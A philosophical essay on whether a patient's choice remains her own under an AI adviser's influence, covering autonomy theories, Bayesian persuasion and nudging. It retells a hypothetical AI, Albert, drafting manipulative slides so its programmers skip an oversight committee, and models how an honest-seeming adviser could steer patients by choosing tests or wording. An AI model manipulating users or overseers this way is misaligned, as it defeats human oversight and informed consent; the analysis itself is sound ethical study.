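The adviser could also produce the endorsement itself. Suppose it tells Mara for several weeks that she has let fear run her life and that she would be happier if she acted on hope. She comes to agree, and then hope leads her to accept. A good friend might say the same things, and we would call it encouragement. Frankfurt thinks that even if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, she is still responsible for what she then does, because circumstances beyond our control shape everybody's character. This view is consistent, but it oddly implies that the more thoroughly an adviser remade Mara's motives, the less conflict she would feel and the more clearly her choice would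 count as her own.

Gerald Dworkin tried to avoid this by defining autonomy as "authenticity plus procedural independence". To be autonomous, Mara must identify with her motives, and she must have come to do so without influences that subvert her reflection, such as deception or hypnosis. This definition rules out the lie, but it helps less with the encouragement, because we would first need to know whether several weeks of encouragement subverts or improves her reflection.

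### How the motives came about

Alfred Mele describes two very different people, Ann and Beth. Somebody secretly brainwashes Beth overnight, and in the morning she has almost exactly Ann's values and desires. If both women then do the same thing for the same reasons, a theory of freedom based only on their present states of mind implies that they are equally free. Many philosophers think that Ann acts freely and Beth does not. If they are right, the difference must lie in the women's histories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to sunburn, because a burn from a stove is not sunburn even if it looks the same.

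In John Christman's theory, whether a motive is a person's own depends partly on its history. He asks whether she would feel alienated from the motive if she reflected on how she came to have it. She doesn't have to actually reflect, but the reflection must be one that nothing would distort. Feeling alienated means rejecting the motive as not really hers, which is more than mild regret.

This gives more plausible results in Mara's case than Frankfurt's theory does. She would probably disown her decision if she learned that the adviser had doubled its real estimate, but she might be grateful if she learned that it had encouraged her because it thought she would regret giving in to fear.

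But the adviser might also have shaped her reaction. Suppose, over years of minor advice, it has convinced Mara that good advisers spare their patients discouraging facts. She has the operation, later learns about the discouraging trial that it left out, and sincerely says it did the right thing. If her approval settles the matter, an adviser can use any method, provided it first teaches her to approve of that method. But we can't simply dismiss her approval, because some patients reach the same view by themselves and ask their doctors not to tell them the odds.

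Christman can reply that the adviser distorted her reflection. That reply depends on what counts as distortion, just as Dworkin's account depended on what counts as procedural independence. It might help to let Mara discuss the omitted trial with people the adviser did not choose, including someone who thinks patients should hear everything. If she stopped approving within an afternoon, that would be strong evidence that her approval had depended on the adviser, but if she still approved, the question would remain open.

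Mele proposes a less demanding condition on a person's history. She must not have values that she cannot give up and that she acquired in a way that bypassed her capacity to evaluate them. Beth fails this condition. Mara usually meets it, since an adviser that lies to her about an operation has not installed any values in her. But Mele also requires that a person's beliefs allow her to deliberate well, so the lie could still count against Mara's autonomy.

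### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person has the control moral responsibility requires if the process that produces her action, which they call its mechanism, is her own and responds to reasons in a sane, coherent pattern. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matilda is enjoying a dance so much that she would not stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000. If $1,000 were the only sum she would stop for, something would be wrong with how she responds to reasons. But she can have the required control without responding to every good reason. For instance, she might keep dancing after hearing that her mother has been hurt.

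We can apply this to Mara by changing one fact at a time. She would refuse the operation if she thought it had a 20% chance of helping her. She would ask for another surgeon if she heard that hers had never performed it. These responses make sense together, so she meets the condition.

Mara meets this condition even when the adviser lies. The lie works only because she responds to reasons. The adviser tells her 60% because she would refuse at 30%. Her reasoning is intact, but it relies on a false number. Fischer and Ravizza can say that ignorance excuses people in a different way from lack of control. That seems right about blame, but it leaves Mara's main complaint about the lie outside their account of control.

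Other kinds of influence do weaken her responsiveness. If daily messages have worn Mara down so far that she would accept the operation even at 20%, her decision no longer depends on the facts that matter to her. Framing is a milder case. Accepting at "90% survive" but refusing at "10% die" resembles stopping for $1,000 but not for $1,001, because the two reasons are equally strong. But Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness, so she might meet their standard despite one inconsistency.

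They also require a person to have taken responsibility for the mechanism. She must see that her actions affect the world, accept that others may fairly hold her to account for them, and have reached these beliefs without brainwashing or trickery. Critics object that a sufficiently thorough manipulator could arrange this whole process too. But Mara took responsibility for her decisions while growing up, long before she met the adviser, so one piece of bad advice does not undo that.

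### Other people's respect and power

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a "deferential wife" who willingly puts her husband's interests before her own because of how she was brought up. Even if she endorses her motives and approves of her upbringing, many feminist philosophers doubt that she is autonomous. Some argue that autonomy depends partly on a person's relations with others. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected this work in *Relational Autonomy* (2000).

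Mackenzie later distinguished three dimensions of autonomy:

- self-determination, which requires freedom and real opportunities;
- self-governance, which requires the skills to make choices that express who one is;
- self-authorisation, which requires regarding oneself as entitled to decide, and recognition of this by others.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, similarly treat respect from others and self-respect as parts of autonomy. People who keep hearing that they cannot run their own lives may come to believe it. An adviser that tells Mara every day that she could never understand the evidence might therefore reduce her autonomy, even if its medical advice is excellent. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that there are norms for how AI systems ought to be, and that designers and users have duties to make the systems meet those norms. They do not think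 an AI system can itself literally respect or disrespect her, since it is not a moral agent.

An adviser could also fake this kind of support. Suppose it praises Mara's intelligence, tells her that only she can decide, and then lies about her chances. She feels entitled to decide, and her family and surgeon treat her that way. A theory based only on recognition and self-respect would leave out the lie.

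Marina Oshana puts more weight on who has power over a person's life. In her view, a monk who has handed control of his life to his superiors is not autonomous, however gladly he obeys them, though she need not conclude that anyone may interfere with him. This gives a good reason to worry about an adviser that controls everything Mara can find out. But the monk may have thought harder about how to live than most people ever do, and he could reasonably insist that joining the order was his own choice, and perhaps that staying is too.

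### Pereboom's four cases and Mele's zygote

Philosophers of free will discuss much more extreme manipulation. They ask whether anyone could have free will if determinism were true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature together settled everything that happens. Compatibilists say yes, and incompatibilists say no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) points out that determinism would not make deliberation useless. Mara's decision would still cause her to sign the form, even if earlier events had caused her decision.

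Derk Pereboom (2001) argues for incompatibilism using four cases in which a man called Plum commits a murder. In each, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for free action, such as endorsing his desires and responding to reasons.

1. Neuroscientists directly control Plum's brain from moment to moment and cause him to decide on the murder.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum long in advance, so that after an apparently normal life he will reason his way to the murder.
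3. Strict indoctrination throughout Plum's childhood has the same result.
4. Nobody manipulates Plum. He grows up normally in a deterministic world, and earlier causes lead him to commit the murder.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not free or responsible when the neuroscientists control him from moment to moment. It hardly seems to matter if they instead did their work years earlier, or if Plum's community indoctrinated him to the same effect, so he is not responsible in those cases either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does. But in a deterministic world, that is equally true when nobody manipulates him. If the explanation is correct, nobody in such a world acts freely.

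Mele's zygote argument does without any tampering. In a deterministic world, a goddess called Diana creates a zygote so that thirty years later the resulting man, Ernie, will do exactly what she wants. Ernie grows up, reflects and forms his own values. Another man, Bernie, goes through a normal deterministic life that nobody planned, and he ends up doing the same thing. The argument then runs:

1. Ernie does not act freely, because of how Diana created his zygote.
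2. Bernie does not differ from Ernie in any way that matters to freedom.
3. So Bernie does not act freely either, and nor does anybody else in a deterministic world.

Mele does not endorse this conclusion, because he is neutral between compatibilism and incompatibilism.

Compatibilists who take a "hard line" accept that the manipulated person acts freely. Frankfurt says this of Plum. Mele thinks compatibilists should say the same of Ernie, whose history contains everything a historical theory could reasonably require. Fischer takes the intermediate position that manipulated Plum is morally responsible but not blameworthy.

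Compatibilists who take a "soft line" argue that manipulation differs from ordinary causes. Demetriou defends this reply in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* (2010), though she concedes that compatibilists had struggled with Pereboom's argument for over a decade. The soft line works well for Beth, whose new values have no connection with her past, but less well for Plum, because Pereboom can give him whatever history a compatibilist asks for.

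There is also a more general objection, which depends on why Ernie is unfree. If he is unfree because Diana planned his life, then Bernie is different, because nobody planned his. If he is unfree because earlier causes determined what he did, then a compatibilist has no new reason to agree. In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) considers four readings of Mele's argument and concludes that none of them threatens compatibilism. Defenders can reply that Diana's plan only helps us notice something that was already true of Bernie. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how far we trust our first reaction to Ernie.

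### From reprogramming to advice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the treatment of Plum "global manipulation", because all or most of his mind is programmed. Ordinary manipulation, such as a guilt trip, leaves most of a person's mind unchanged. Few philosophers have studied how the two are related, so it is unclear whether ordinary manipulation partly removes the freedom that global manipulation removes entirely.

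Pereboom's own conclusion is too general to help much with advice. According to the *Precis of Derk Perebooms Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he thinks that we lack the relevant kind of free will, and that the leading theory on which we might have it does not fit our best physics. If he is right, Mara lacks it whether her adviser lies to her, tells her the truth, or she has no adviser at all. He also thinks that we could still have morality and meaning without it. We would still need to tell good advice from bad, but we could not appeal to this kind of free will to do so.

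The compatibilist replies are more useful. If Ernie is free although Diana planned his whole life, then the adviser's expecting and wanting Mara to accept can't be enough to make her unfree. We would have to point to something the adviser did to her. On the soft line, the obvious candidate is that it bypassed her ability to evaluate what it told her. Neuroscientists who control Plum's brain do this completely. An adviser that lies about a success rate does not, because Mara still considers the number and judges it for herself.

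Of these cases, Plum's indoctrinated childhood is the closest to something an adviser could really do. Ishtiyaque Haji gives the example of a child whose parents beat her into being sweet. Her sweetness is not authentically hers, because they gave her no chance to understand or question it. An AI adviser consulted every day since early childhood could shape a person's values without violence, and perhaps without anyone noticing. Laitinen and Sahlgren single out this period as one where AI raises special concerns. Mara started using her adviser as an adult, so she has values of her own to compare with its advice.

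### The case that Mara still chooses

In 2005 Sarah Buss argued that manipulation and deception do not generally prevent people from making autonomous choices. A deceiver changes the circumstances in which Mara has to choose, but she still considers her situation as she sees it and makes up her own mind. Everybody decides with incomplete and partly false information, and people often fall in love because of influences they do not notice. If this were enough to destroy autonomy, hardly anyone would ever have it. Buss therefore rejects the usual explanation of why manipulation is wrong, which is that it undermines autonomy.

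Comparing a lie with an honest mistake supports her argument. Suppose an honest adviser tells Mara 60% because it relied on a faulty study. She forms the same false belief a lie would have given her and reasons from it equally well. If the decision is still hers after the honest mistake, it's hard to see how anything in her own mind could make it less hers after a lie.

The difference is that the lying adviser picks whichever number is most likely to get Mara to accept. A critic of Buss could say that a choice is less a person's own when someone else settles its outcome in this way. Buss could answer that the adviser wrongs Mara without making her choice any less her own. Both can agree that Mara chose an operation she thought had a 60% chance of helping her, so her decision does not show that she would accept one with a 30% chance.

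Christian List's account of free will also favours the view that she chose. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three conditions, which he applies to humans as well as machines:

- **Intentional agency:** the person can act towards goals, on the basis of beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** she has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** her beliefs, desires and other intentional states are the causes that make the difference to what she does.

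List does not require a person to have controlled everything that shaped her character, because nobody has and no judge asks for it. His conditions are meant to separate a competent adult who signs a contract from someone who is sleepwalking, intoxicated or acting under a compulsion. Mara plainly belongs with the competent adult, because she has goals, could refuse, and would refuse if her beliefs were different. This is still true if the adviser gave her one of those beliefs by lying.

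Frankfurt would deny that Mara needs alternatives. In his 1969 example, a powerful being, Black, wants Jones to make a certain decision and will interfere if Jones is about to make a different one. Jones decides as Black wants for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones seems responsible, although he apparently could not have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the reply that Black could take away Jones's alternatives, but Jones still has them because Black never does so. Similarly, suppose Mara's adviser explains the operation honestly but would have lied if she had hesitated. She does not hesitate, so the adviser never lies. Mara has an excellent reason to find another adviser, but her decision still seems to be her own on either view of Jones.

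Most advised choices will meet List's conditions, including many that went badly wrong. The conditions are still strict enough for their purpose. Courts need to know whether a defendant was in control of his actions, and a man who commits fraud on bad advice usually was. Mara has the narrower question of how far this particular decision reflects her own values and the facts.

### Damage without a manipulator

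Mara's autonomy can suffer even if nobody intends to influence her. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) makes this argument about social media. In its example, Alice has been planning to spend her free evenings learning French. One evening, an algorithm shows her pictures of friends at parties and then an advertisement for concerts, because users like her tend to click on such advertisements when they feel insecure. She buys two tickets. It may be impossible to find anyone who intended to make her feel insecure.

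Graff proposes two conditions for an autonomous life. The first is that a person can act for normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count in favour of what she does, rather than only seeming to. If someone goes to a dentist to relieve his pain, but the dentist got through dental school by bribery and has no idea how to help him, he is mistaken about having a good reason to go. The second is that a person's decisions fit together with her wider commitments and plans. Alice might have a good reason to go to a concert, but if she acts on such reasons every evening, she will never carry out her plan to learn French.

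An influence can damage either condition by weakening the person's abilities or by making them hard to use. For Mara, this gives four possibilities.

| | Acting for good reasons | Acting in line with her plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakens her ability** | After years of following recommendations without reading the explanations, she is worse at weighing evidence. | The adviser's constant doubts lower her self-esteem until she gives up any plan it questions. |
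| **Makes her ability hard to use** | The adviser presents a badly flawed study as good evidence. | It brings up surgery whenever she is in pain, although she had decided to wait until her daughter finishes school. |

Graff thinks that influencing people is wrong if it predictably puts their autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless other considerations outweigh this. He compares it to negligence, where a housing company is to blame if its building collapses on the tenants, whatever it intended. A developer that rewards acceptances could therefore be at fault even if no one can prove that Mara's own decision suffered.

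His account has two limits here. He treats autonomy as a matter of degree and mostly as a feature of a whole life, so one evening at a concert hardly matters. Mara's operation is also a single decision, but if it is irreversible, it could affect her plans for decades. His first condition also doesn't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, because a false statement cannot count in favour of anything, whoever made it. That fits the concern with risk, but it doesn't explain why people resent being lied to.

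Mara also may not have been fully autonomous before the adviser said anything. If the operation has a 60% chance of helping her, refusing it because her first guess was 30% would have been a poor response to her reasons. On Graff's account, an honest explanation makes her more autonomous, even though it changes her decision.

The philosopher Carina Prunkl also distinguishes authenticity from agency. A choice is authentic if the beliefs, values and motives behind it are the person's own. Agency is the ability to make choices that matter and carry them out, which requires real options. Mara could have authenticity without agency if she had good reasons to prefer physiotherapy but her clinic offered only surgery. She could have agency without authenticity if the clinic offered five treatments and she wanted surgery only because the adviser had played on her fears. The first problem calls for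 more options and the second for a more careful adviser, and neither remedy would fix the other problem.

A lack of options can also change what people want. Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides he does not want them. If the adviser never mentions physiotherapy, Mara may come to think of herself as someone who prefers quick solutions, and surgery will then look like her own preference.

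### Verdicts on Mara's choice

The table compares three versions of the advice. In each, Mara moves from 30% to 60% and accepts the operation. The honest adviser believes 60% and explains why. The liar believes 30% but says 60%. The selective adviser says only true things but leaves out the trial, because it expects her to refuse if she knows about it. Assume that she would refuse if she knew about the lie or the trial, and that the adviser has not shaped her views about what advisers may do.

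Honest advice doesn't make Mara's choice any less her own under any of the theories. For the other two advisers, the verdict depends mainly on whether a theory is only about how Mara decides or also about where her information came from. Christman's verdicts would change if the adviser had taught her to approve of its methods. Mackenzie's and Oshana's verdicts are the least certain, because their theories are mostly about a person's standing and power over her life as a whole.

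| Is the choice Mara's own? | Honest adviser | Adviser that lies | Adviser that selects true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: endorsement | Yes | Yes, if she is wholehearted | Yes, if she is wholehearted |
| Dworkin: endorsement reached independently | Yes | No | No, if the selection subverts her reflection |
| Christman: no alienation from its history | Yes | No, because she would disown it | Probably not |
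| Mele: no implanted values, and beliefs that let her deliberate well | Yes | Probably not, because of the false belief | Doubtful |
| Fischer and Ravizza: responsiveness to reasons | Yes | Yes, though ignorance may excuse her | Yes, though ignorance may excuse her |
| Mackenzie, Oshana: respect and power | Yes, if she has real options and others respect her decision | Doubtful, because the adviser controls the outcome | Doubtful, for the same reason |
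| Graff: good reasons that fit her plans | Yes, and more so than without advice | No, because a falsehood is not a reason | Only partly, because she misjudges how strong her reasons are |
| Buss: making up her own mind | Yes | Yes, though the adviser may wrong her | Yes, though the adviser may wrong her |
| List: agency, alternatives and control | Yes | Yes | Yes |

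## Advisers that can predict the effect of every wording

The selective adviser had to leave out a trial to get Mara to accept. An adviser with a good enough model of her might be able to tell her every relevant fact and still choose the order, emphasis and words that it predicts will lead her to accept.

The LessWrong discussion *What should a friendly AI do in this situation* starts with a story about Albert, a young AI system whose programmers let it improve itself slowly so that they can check each change. Albert learns that a financial company is letting another AI improve as fast as it can. It concludes that its programmers should speed up its own improvement, and prepares accurate slides to tell them so. But it predicts that they will respond by waiting for an oversight committee, as their contract requires. It then drafts a second set, which echoes horror films they have seen and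 exploits their poor grasp of exponential growth, and predicts that this set will persuade them. The post asks which set a truly friendly AI would show.

One participant replied that even the neutral slides would be manipulative. If Albert can reliably predict how people will respond, then any information it gives them changes what they do in a way it foresees. Applied to Mara, the argument runs:

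1. The adviser can present the facts in several ways, all of them true.
2. It can predict what Mara will decide after each one.
3. She would accept after some of them and refuse after others.
4. It has to choose one, because saying nothing also has a predictable effect.
5. So when it picks the presentation, it picks her decision.
6. Anyone who picks another person's decision in this way manipulates her.
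7. So the adviser cannot advise Mara without manipulating her.

The second and third premises are factual claims that will often be false. If Mara already thought the operation had a 95% chance of helping her, she would probably accept it however the adviser described it. The sixth premise is the weakest. Suppose you smell gas in your neighbour's flat and know that she will leave if you tell her and stay if you don't. Your choice determines what she does, but telling her isn't manipulation, because the gas is a good reason to leave and you told her about it for that reason. The premise is much more plausible when two presentations give Mara the same reasons and the adviser picks one because she will accept after hearing it. Whether a predictive adviser manipulates her therefore depends on how it chooses what to say.

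### Steering someone who reasons perfectly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an honest adviser could steer Mara without exploiting her mistakes. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He must report the full result of his investigation, but he can choose what to investigate. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and convicts if the chance is at least 50%, the same numbers as in Mara's case.

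Suppose Mara's adviser wants her to accept the operation whether or not it would help. It can choose which diagnostic test to run, and it will recommend the operation if the result is positive. Mara knows how the test works, and the adviser reports the result honestly. A perfect test would be positive for 30 patients in 100, and only those 30 would accept.

The adviser can get more acceptances with a worse test. Suppose the result is positive for every patient who would benefit and for a share q of those who would not. After a positive result, Mara's chance of benefiting is

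0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 50% as long as q is no more than 3/7, so the adviser chooses a test with q = 3/7. (The model assumes that she accepts at exactly 50%.) Out of 100 patients like Mara:

| | No advice | Perfect test | Adviser's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and benefit | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Accept and do not benefit | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Refuse, but would have benefited | 30 | 0 | 0 |
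| Refuse, and would not have benefited | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Right decisions | 70 | 100 | 70 |

Mara now accepts 60% of the time, twice as often as with a perfect test, but she decides correctly no more often than she would without advice. When B equals C, she also gains nothing on average, because in every 100 cases 30 useless operations cancel out 30 successful ones.

The adviser has been honest throughout. It learns only the test result, so after a positive one it also thinks Mara's chance is 50%, and it can tell her so. But if it already knew who would benefit and applied the same rule to its recommendations, it would recommend 30 operations that it knew to be useless. That would be honest only if Mara understood that its recommendations followed such a rule.

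The trick works because Mara accepts once her belief reaches 50%. Her beliefs after the test must average out to her belief before it: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The adviser can't raise this average, but it can choose how to spread her beliefs around it. A negative result lowers her belief from 30% to 0%, which doesn't hurt the adviser because she would have refused at 30% anyway. A positive result raises it to 50%, just enough for her to accept. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this pattern is quite general. When the person does what the persuader likes least, she is certain that it is right, and when she does what he wants, she is usually indifferent between that and something he likes less.

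Mara can do better by demanding stronger evidence. If her threshold is t, the adviser can get her to accept at most 0.3/t of the time, which is 40% for a threshold of 75%. At that threshold, the adviser needs a test that gives a false positive for only 10 patients in 100. If Mara could convince the adviser, before it chose the test, that she would refuse anything below 75%, she would decide correctly 90% of the time, even if her real threshold was 50%.

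The model makes strong assumptions, including that Mara and the adviser start with the same beliefs. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Bayesian persuasion*, which applies the model to persuasive AI, doubts that anyone could define the possible states of the world in most practical cases. The operation case avoids this problem because it needs only two states, one in which the operation would help and one in which it would not.

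### If the adviser cannot commit itself

The adviser needs to make a commitment that Mara can rely on. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) divides this requirement into three parts: Mara knows which test the adviser chose, the adviser discloses everything it finds, and it cannot fake a result.

Without any of these, Mara has only the adviser's word to rely on. An adviser that always wants her to accept would recommend the operation to everybody, so she would ignore the recommendation and refuse. Refusing protects her from 30 useless operations in 100, but she also misses the 30 that would have helped.

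Now suppose the adviser knows whether the operation would help and can prove whatever it says, but may keep quiet. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova, 2022) points out that the prosecutor can no longer get his 60%. Similarly, if Mara accepted after an uninformative answer, the adviser would give that answer to everyone, including the 70 patients who would not benefit. She therefore accepts only when the adviser proves that the operation would help, which is 30% of the time.

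This protection disappears when the facts come in degrees. Suppose the benefit of the operation varies evenly between 0 and 100 points across patients, and Mara wants it only if she would gain at least 70. The adviser tells her, "You would gain at least 40 points." This is true for 60% of patients, and half of them would gain at least 70. Mara therefore puts her chance of gaining enough at 50%, and accepts. The adviser again secures acceptance in 60% of cases, without commitment or false statements. Titova and Zhang (2025), in a later paper also called *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, find that proof can replace commitment in this way only under two conditions. The adviser must have an ideal outcome that does not require treating identical cases differently at random, and that outcome must leave it at least as well off in every state as revealing the state would.

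Mara can defend herself by assuming the worst about vague answers. If she treats "at least 40" as 40, she refuses, so whenever her gain would be 70 or more, the adviser has to say so precisely. Titova's model also allows this outcome, which is the worst one for the persuader. In practice, Mara could ask for the exact figure and refuse if she doesn't get it, but this would punish an honest adviser that doesn't know the figure.

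Arieli and Stewart keep only the condition that the adviser cannot fake results. The adviser runs tests in private and shows Mara only the result it likes best, without telling her how many tests it ran. Suppose it can run one test half the time, two a quarter of the time, three an eighth of the time, and so on. It uses a test that is positive for everybody who would benefit and for 3/11 of those who would not. If Mara knew it had run only one test, a positive result would put her chance of benefiting at 61%. Allowing for negative results she may not have seen lowers her estimate to exactly 50%. She accepts, and the adviser gets its 60% again. She is right to suspect hidden results, but the adviser has already allowed for her suspicion by using a better test.

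An AI adviser could probably commit to a rule more credibly than a human could, because its developer could publish the rule and auditors could confirm that the adviser always follows it. This would usually reassure people, but it would also give the adviser the commitment it needs. A patient should therefore also ask who chose the rule and whether a more informative one was available.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a persuader gains at least as much from full commitment as from any other way of communicating. If patients like Mara reason correctly and know how the adviser behaves, at most 60% of them will accept. If more accept, they are misjudging something, such as the adviser's honesty or what its wording indicates.

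### When the wording changes the starting point

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, two true sentences with the same content have the same effect. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to this model. The wording first sets the person's starting belief, perhaps irrationally, and she then updates that belief correctly on the evidence she receives.

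Even a small effect on Mara's starting belief could do a lot of harm. Suppose the adviser raises her estimate from 30% to 40% by first telling her a true story about a patient who recovered. It can then use a test that is positive for two thirds of those who would not benefit, and a positive result will still raise her estimate to 50%. About 77 patients in 100 would then accept, and 47 of them would gain nothing. Only 53% of all patients would decide correctly, fewer than if they had received no advice.

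But the adviser has to predict the effect of its wording, and Dütting and colleagues prove that when the evidence is fixed, a tiny error in this prediction can have a very large effect. Suppose the adviser has committed to the 3/7 test and expects its wording to leave Mara at 30%, but it leaves her at 29%. A positive result takes her to only 49%, and she refuses every time. If the adviser can choose the test and the wording together, it can leave itself a margin. A test that gives false hope to 27 patients instead of 30 would still persuade her if she started at 28%, and the adviser would lose only three acceptances in 100. An adviser that also controls the evidence can therefore steer with rough predictions, so the second premise of the prediction argument is stronger than it needs to be.

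Dütting and colleagues used language models to predict the effects of wording in a case study about advertising. They call their tests of the models' accuracy preliminary, so the results do not show that an AI system could predict how wording would affect a frightened patient.

### Nudges and unavoidable framing

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes Bayesian persuasion as a popular mathematical model of nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for subtle influences that are meant to help people choose better. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein repeats their definition of a nudge as any aspect of how a choice is arranged that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. He argues that nudges respect people because they preserve freedom of choice. A cafeteria manager who puts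 the fruit at eye level is nudging her customers. If a surgeon thinks Mara should accept surgery, and so tells her that 90% of patients survive rather than that 10% die, he is nudging her.

The surgeon can reply that he has to say something, and that even if he gives both figures, he has to give one first. Sunstein (2015), in *The Ethics of Nudging*, therefore thinks it is pointless to object to nudging as such, though reasonable to object to particular nudges. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, consider the stronger conclusion that if the setting will influence people anyway, we should arrange it to promote their welfare as well as we can.

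The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this one. In *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, Douglas makes a similar objection to the idea that nudges are harmless because they only replace one influence with another of the same kind. He argues that this defence would also excuse a neurochemical intervention that seems wrong.

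These replies refute the claim that inevitability is enough to justify a nudge. They don't show that the surgeon's nudge is wrong, since Jones could have kept his elbows in, whereas the surgeon has to say something. He needs a reason for choosing one wording over the other, and "patients understand this one better" is a much better reason than "this one will make her accept". *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen 2022) defends intentional nudges, but reports critics' objection that a person who shapes choices intentionally imposes his own judgement on others, and that this is avoidable.

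Mara's good reasoning after hearing the surgeon does not settle the matter either. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudges can be compatible with good reasoning, but that this creates a different worry about manipulation, which is that the designer can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designer's ends. The adviser with the 3/7 test relied on Mara in this way.

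### Rules for choosing among true presentations

Suppose the adviser predicts that Mara will accept if it says "90% survive" and refuse if it says "10% die". It could follow any of several rules to avoid deciding for her, but each has a drawback.

The adviser could ignore the predicted effect and always use the same wording. One participant in the discussion about Albert wanted to go further and forbid an AI system from even simulating how it could manipulate its programmers. A fixed wording stops the adviser from adapting its message to Mara's weaknesses. But whoever chooses the wording still influences thousands of patients, and could choose it to get more of them to accept. The adviser would also have to ignore useful predictions, for example that Mara will misread "10% die" as the risk for each year of her life.

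A better version of the rule would let the adviser use predictions of what Mara will understand, but not of what she will decide. The adviser would choose the explanation that best prepared her to answer questions about her options, and a hospital could check this with a short quiz. This resembles what Neil Levy calls "nudges to reason", which aim to make people more receptive to evidence. Levy thinks they respect autonomy, though Keeling, in *Autonomy, nudging and post-truth politics*, argues that he fails to show this. The rule also can't settle the choice between two equally clear wordings, and "90% survive" and "10% die" may well be equally clear.

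The adviser could toss a coin to choose between the two wordings. The coin would then determine Mara's decision, and she has no more reason to let a coin decide about her operation than to let the adviser decide. Randomising is more useful to other people. If 55% of patients accept after one wording and 45% after the other, the hospital learns that the wording changes the decision of at least a tenth of them. But the coin and the list of wordings both have to be fair. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a persuader can reproduce any random mixture of tests with a single test, so randomising doesn't make an adviser less able to steer patients if it can choose the mixture.

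The adviser could also show Mara both versions. If she accepts after reading either one, her decision didn't depend on the wording. If she changes her mind when she reads the second, she at least learns that her preference is unstable, which is worth knowing before an irreversible operation. Reading both takes time and may confuse her. The adviser also still has to choose which few of the many possible versions to show, and in what order. It could reduce its influence by tossing a coin for the order and letting Mara or her surgeon ask for versions of their own.

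A more ambitious rule, suggested by Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, is to steer Mara toward the decision she would make if fully informed. The adviser would say "90% survive" if an informed Mara would accept and "10% die" if she would refuse. This gives her the best result if the adviser's prediction is right, but she can't check that prediction. There may also be no single informed decision to predict. The LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* raises the concern that people who reflect in different orders could end up with very different values. The adviser would then have to choose which informed version of Mara to follow.

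Albert could defend its frightening slides with this rule, because it believes its programmers ought to approve of the result. Several participants objected that Albert is supposed to trust its programmers to catch its mistakes, which it can't do if it overrides them whenever they disagree. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* argues that searching for whatever people would approve of selects for the ability to seduce the judge rather than for quality. An adviser that tested a million explanations against a simulated Mara might find one that impressed the simulation without informing it.

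Another participant suggested that Albert should warn its programmers that it is considering manipulating them. Mara's adviser could similarly say, "I expect you to accept if I put it one way and refuse if I put it another." This warning takes almost no effort and lets her think about why the wording matters to her, but it may not help her resist its influence. De Marco and Douglas (2023) conclude that a nudge's transparency is at best weakly linked to how easily people can resist it.

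For Mara's operation, a combination of methods seems best. The adviser would choose clear explanations without considering whether she will accept the operation, show her both figures in a random order, and tell her if it expects the wording to affect her decision. The adviser would still influence her somewhat, but it would not be steering her toward a particular choice.

### Prediction without steering

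If an adviser predicts Mara's decision without trying to steer it, the prediction does not seem to threaten her freedom. A close friend may know that she will order coffee, but she still chooses it herself. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* defends a similar view about far more capable predictors. If a superintelligence shows you a proof of what you are about to do, you can ignore it and do something else, in which case the proof was wrong. You still make the decision, even if the superintelligence can work out what it will be.

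Critics in the replies pointed out that a system does not have to show you its prediction. If it can predict your response to each input, it can determine what you do by choosing an input that produces a target response. One critic compared this to boiling a kettle, where the person who lights the stove boils the water without controlling the individual molecules. The author replied that someone who is manipulated strongly enough is no longer really present to make the decision. That might be true of a person whose mind has been rewritten, but it doesn't seem to describe Mara after she hears "90% survive".

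The critics are right about steering, but their argument applies only to an adviser with all three abilities, and prediction is only the first. We can separate them by imagining that the adviser had wanted the opposite result and the medical facts were the same. If it would then have chosen the other wording and Mara would have refused, her decision depended on what the adviser wanted. If it instead follows a rule that ignores what she will decide, she hears the same explanation and makes the same decision whatever it wants. The broader worry about determinism would apply to her decision even if nobody could predict it.

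An adviser that can predict a patient this well still has power over her, because it could start steering her at any time and she would probably not notice. An auditor could check for steering by giving the adviser the same simulated patients twice, telling it once that the clinic profits from operations and once that the clinic profits when patients refuse them. If the explanations differ, the adviser is choosing them for some reason other than helping the patients understand.

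## Stories about AI advisers and irreversible choices

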